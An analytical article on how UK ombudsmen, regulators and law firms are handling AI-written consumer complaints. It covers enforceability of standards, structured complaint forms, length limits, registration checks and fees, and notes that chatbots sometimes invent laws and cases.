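Research for the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, surveyed 1,000 adults and reviewed the standards that apply to AI legal tools for consumers. It is sometimes mentioned alongside these tests but did not measure accuracy. According to the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, 58% of those standards are unenforceable guidance, and hardly any were written for such tools. People in the survey wanted a guaranteed minimum of accuracy, and 57% preferred mandatory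 regulation to voluntary standards alone (Legal Services Board, 2026). Without such a rule, a chatbot company has no duty to publish how often its legal answers are wrong. Harris adds that people who act on bad financial advice from a chatbot are unlikely to be able to complain to the ombudsman about it either.

### Guidance for both sides

The easiest response is to teach people to write better complaints and companies to read them sensibly. Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* tells consumers to learn their rights from a reliable source first, then give the chatbot a timeline and check everything it writes. The order matters because Which?'s sample prompt tells the chatbot to write that the bank has broken the rules on refunding fraud victims. A chatbot will usually write this whether or not it is true, so consumers need to find out beforehand whether the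 bank broke the rules.

The Legal Ombudsman's *Data Subject Access Requests, complex complaints and AI* (2026) recommends that law firms telephone clients who complain. In one of its examples, a previously friendly client sends a fierce letter citing five parts of a professional code and three legal cases, two of which don't exist. The firm rings him and learns that he wants an apology and some money off his last bill, and the matter takes an hour. In another example, a firm sorts 45 allegations spread over 35 pages into complaints about time, communication and cost, and answers them in ten pages.

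The firm in the second example also made a reasonable offer, so the ombudsman dismissed the client's complaint and waived the firm's case fee. Law firms have some reason to settle weak complaints to avoid the fee, and waiving it for firms that behave well removes much of that reason.

Public bodies in the UK can't refuse a request for official records just because AI wrote it. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the law on access to those records, said so in guidance issued in May 2026, Media Drum World reports. Authorities can refuse some repeated near-identical requests and organised campaigns. The limit therefore depends on the sender's conduct, and staff don't have to guess which program she used. Manchester City Council's complaints policy similarly holds people responsible for whatever they send.

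### Limits, screening and the people they exclude

UA.News reports that some ombudsmen are introducing length limits for complaints or online forms that restrict attachments. London's road-charge tribunal already has a three-page limit. Such limits could save considerable staff time. If a third of the Financial Ombudsman Service's complaints each took an extra hour, that would add about 76,000 hours a year, the work of nearly 50 full-time staff.

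A length limit won't keep out AI-written complaints, however, because a chatbot can cut twenty pages to two in seconds. The limit will be hardest on people who write without help and struggle to be brief, perhaps because they are distressed or have a complicated history with the company. An ombudsman that sets a limit should let staff waive it and take complaints by phone.

A structured form is a better way to shorten complaints. Shakespeare Martineau recommends separate questions about what happened, when, who was involved, what evidence exists, how it affected the person and what they want. The last question is useful because many AI-written letters leave out what the writer wants, according to an employment specialist quoted by Media Drum World. Such a form gives people with poor written English much of the help they would get from a chatbot, without the legal padding.

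The Financial Ombudsman Service will add a registration stage in 2027 to check that complaints are within its powers and ready to investigate before a caseworker receives them. The Irish ombudsman's figures are a rough guide to how much work such a check can save. Just over 3,100 complaints there did not get past the first stage in 2025, and almost 1,300 of those came from people who had not finished the company's own complaints process. Most of them could complain again later, so an early check does them little harm if the ombudsman tells them what to do next.

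Such a check can go wrong when the company is causing the delay. A quarter of the people who went to the Legal Ombudsman in 2025–26 said they had never received a final response from their lawyer. A form that required a copy of that response would shut them out and reward firms for ignoring complaints. It should accept proof that the consumer complained and that the deadline for a response has passed.

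New rules that took effect in October 2026 also let the financial ombudsman dismiss cases that it considers unsuitable, or that another body is investigating or could resolve better. Used narrowly, this power avoids duplicate work, but a dismissal is harder to recover from than a request for a missing document. Even a neutral-looking rule can affect many people. When the Legal Ombudsman shortened its time limits, one in four complaints fell outside them, according to Legal Futures' *One in four complaints to Legal Ombudsman outside new time limits*. The Legal Ombudsman could still investigate those complaints, and consumers could ask for a review if it refused.

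Charging professional representatives has produced the clearest improvement so far. In 2024–25, before the charges took full effect, representatives withdrew or abandoned more than a third of their complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service. From April to December 2025, the share was just under a fifth. Other changes in the mix of complaints, such as the sharp fall in car-loan cases, may have contributed, but the charge gives representatives a reason to check complaints before filing them.

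Extending the charge to consumers would be much riskier. The National Law Review notes that court fees in England, which start at £35 for claims of up to £300, can filter out AI-written claims. If the loser pays the fee, a £60 claim is worth filing only if the person has at least a 37% chance of winning. Such a fee would stop many weak complaints, but also decent ones from people who can't spare £35 or can't judge their chances.

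Ombudsmen are turning to AI themselves. The Legal Ombudsman planned in 2025 to automate routine tasks and support its decision-making, while the Financial Ombudsman Service says AI will assist its investigators but never replace their judgement. AI summaries could make a 200-page submission manageable if someone checks them against the original. When Priest had language models rewrite US complaints, some of the rewrites changed an important fact despite instructions not to. An investigator who reads only the summary might also miss the one genuine bank letter among 39 references.

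Harris says AI makes a significant difference to some vulnerable and neurodivergent people by helping them explain experiences they would struggle to put into words. He gives no figures. The JUSTICE research found that chatbot users were more likely than others to be young, male and employed, and to seek further help from an advice charity. So the people who most need help with a complaint may often not be using AI, and an ombudsman that tolerates long letters will do little for them. Following up a sample of people who start the new registration form but don't finish it would show whether it is deterring people with bad complaints or people who needed someone to talk to.
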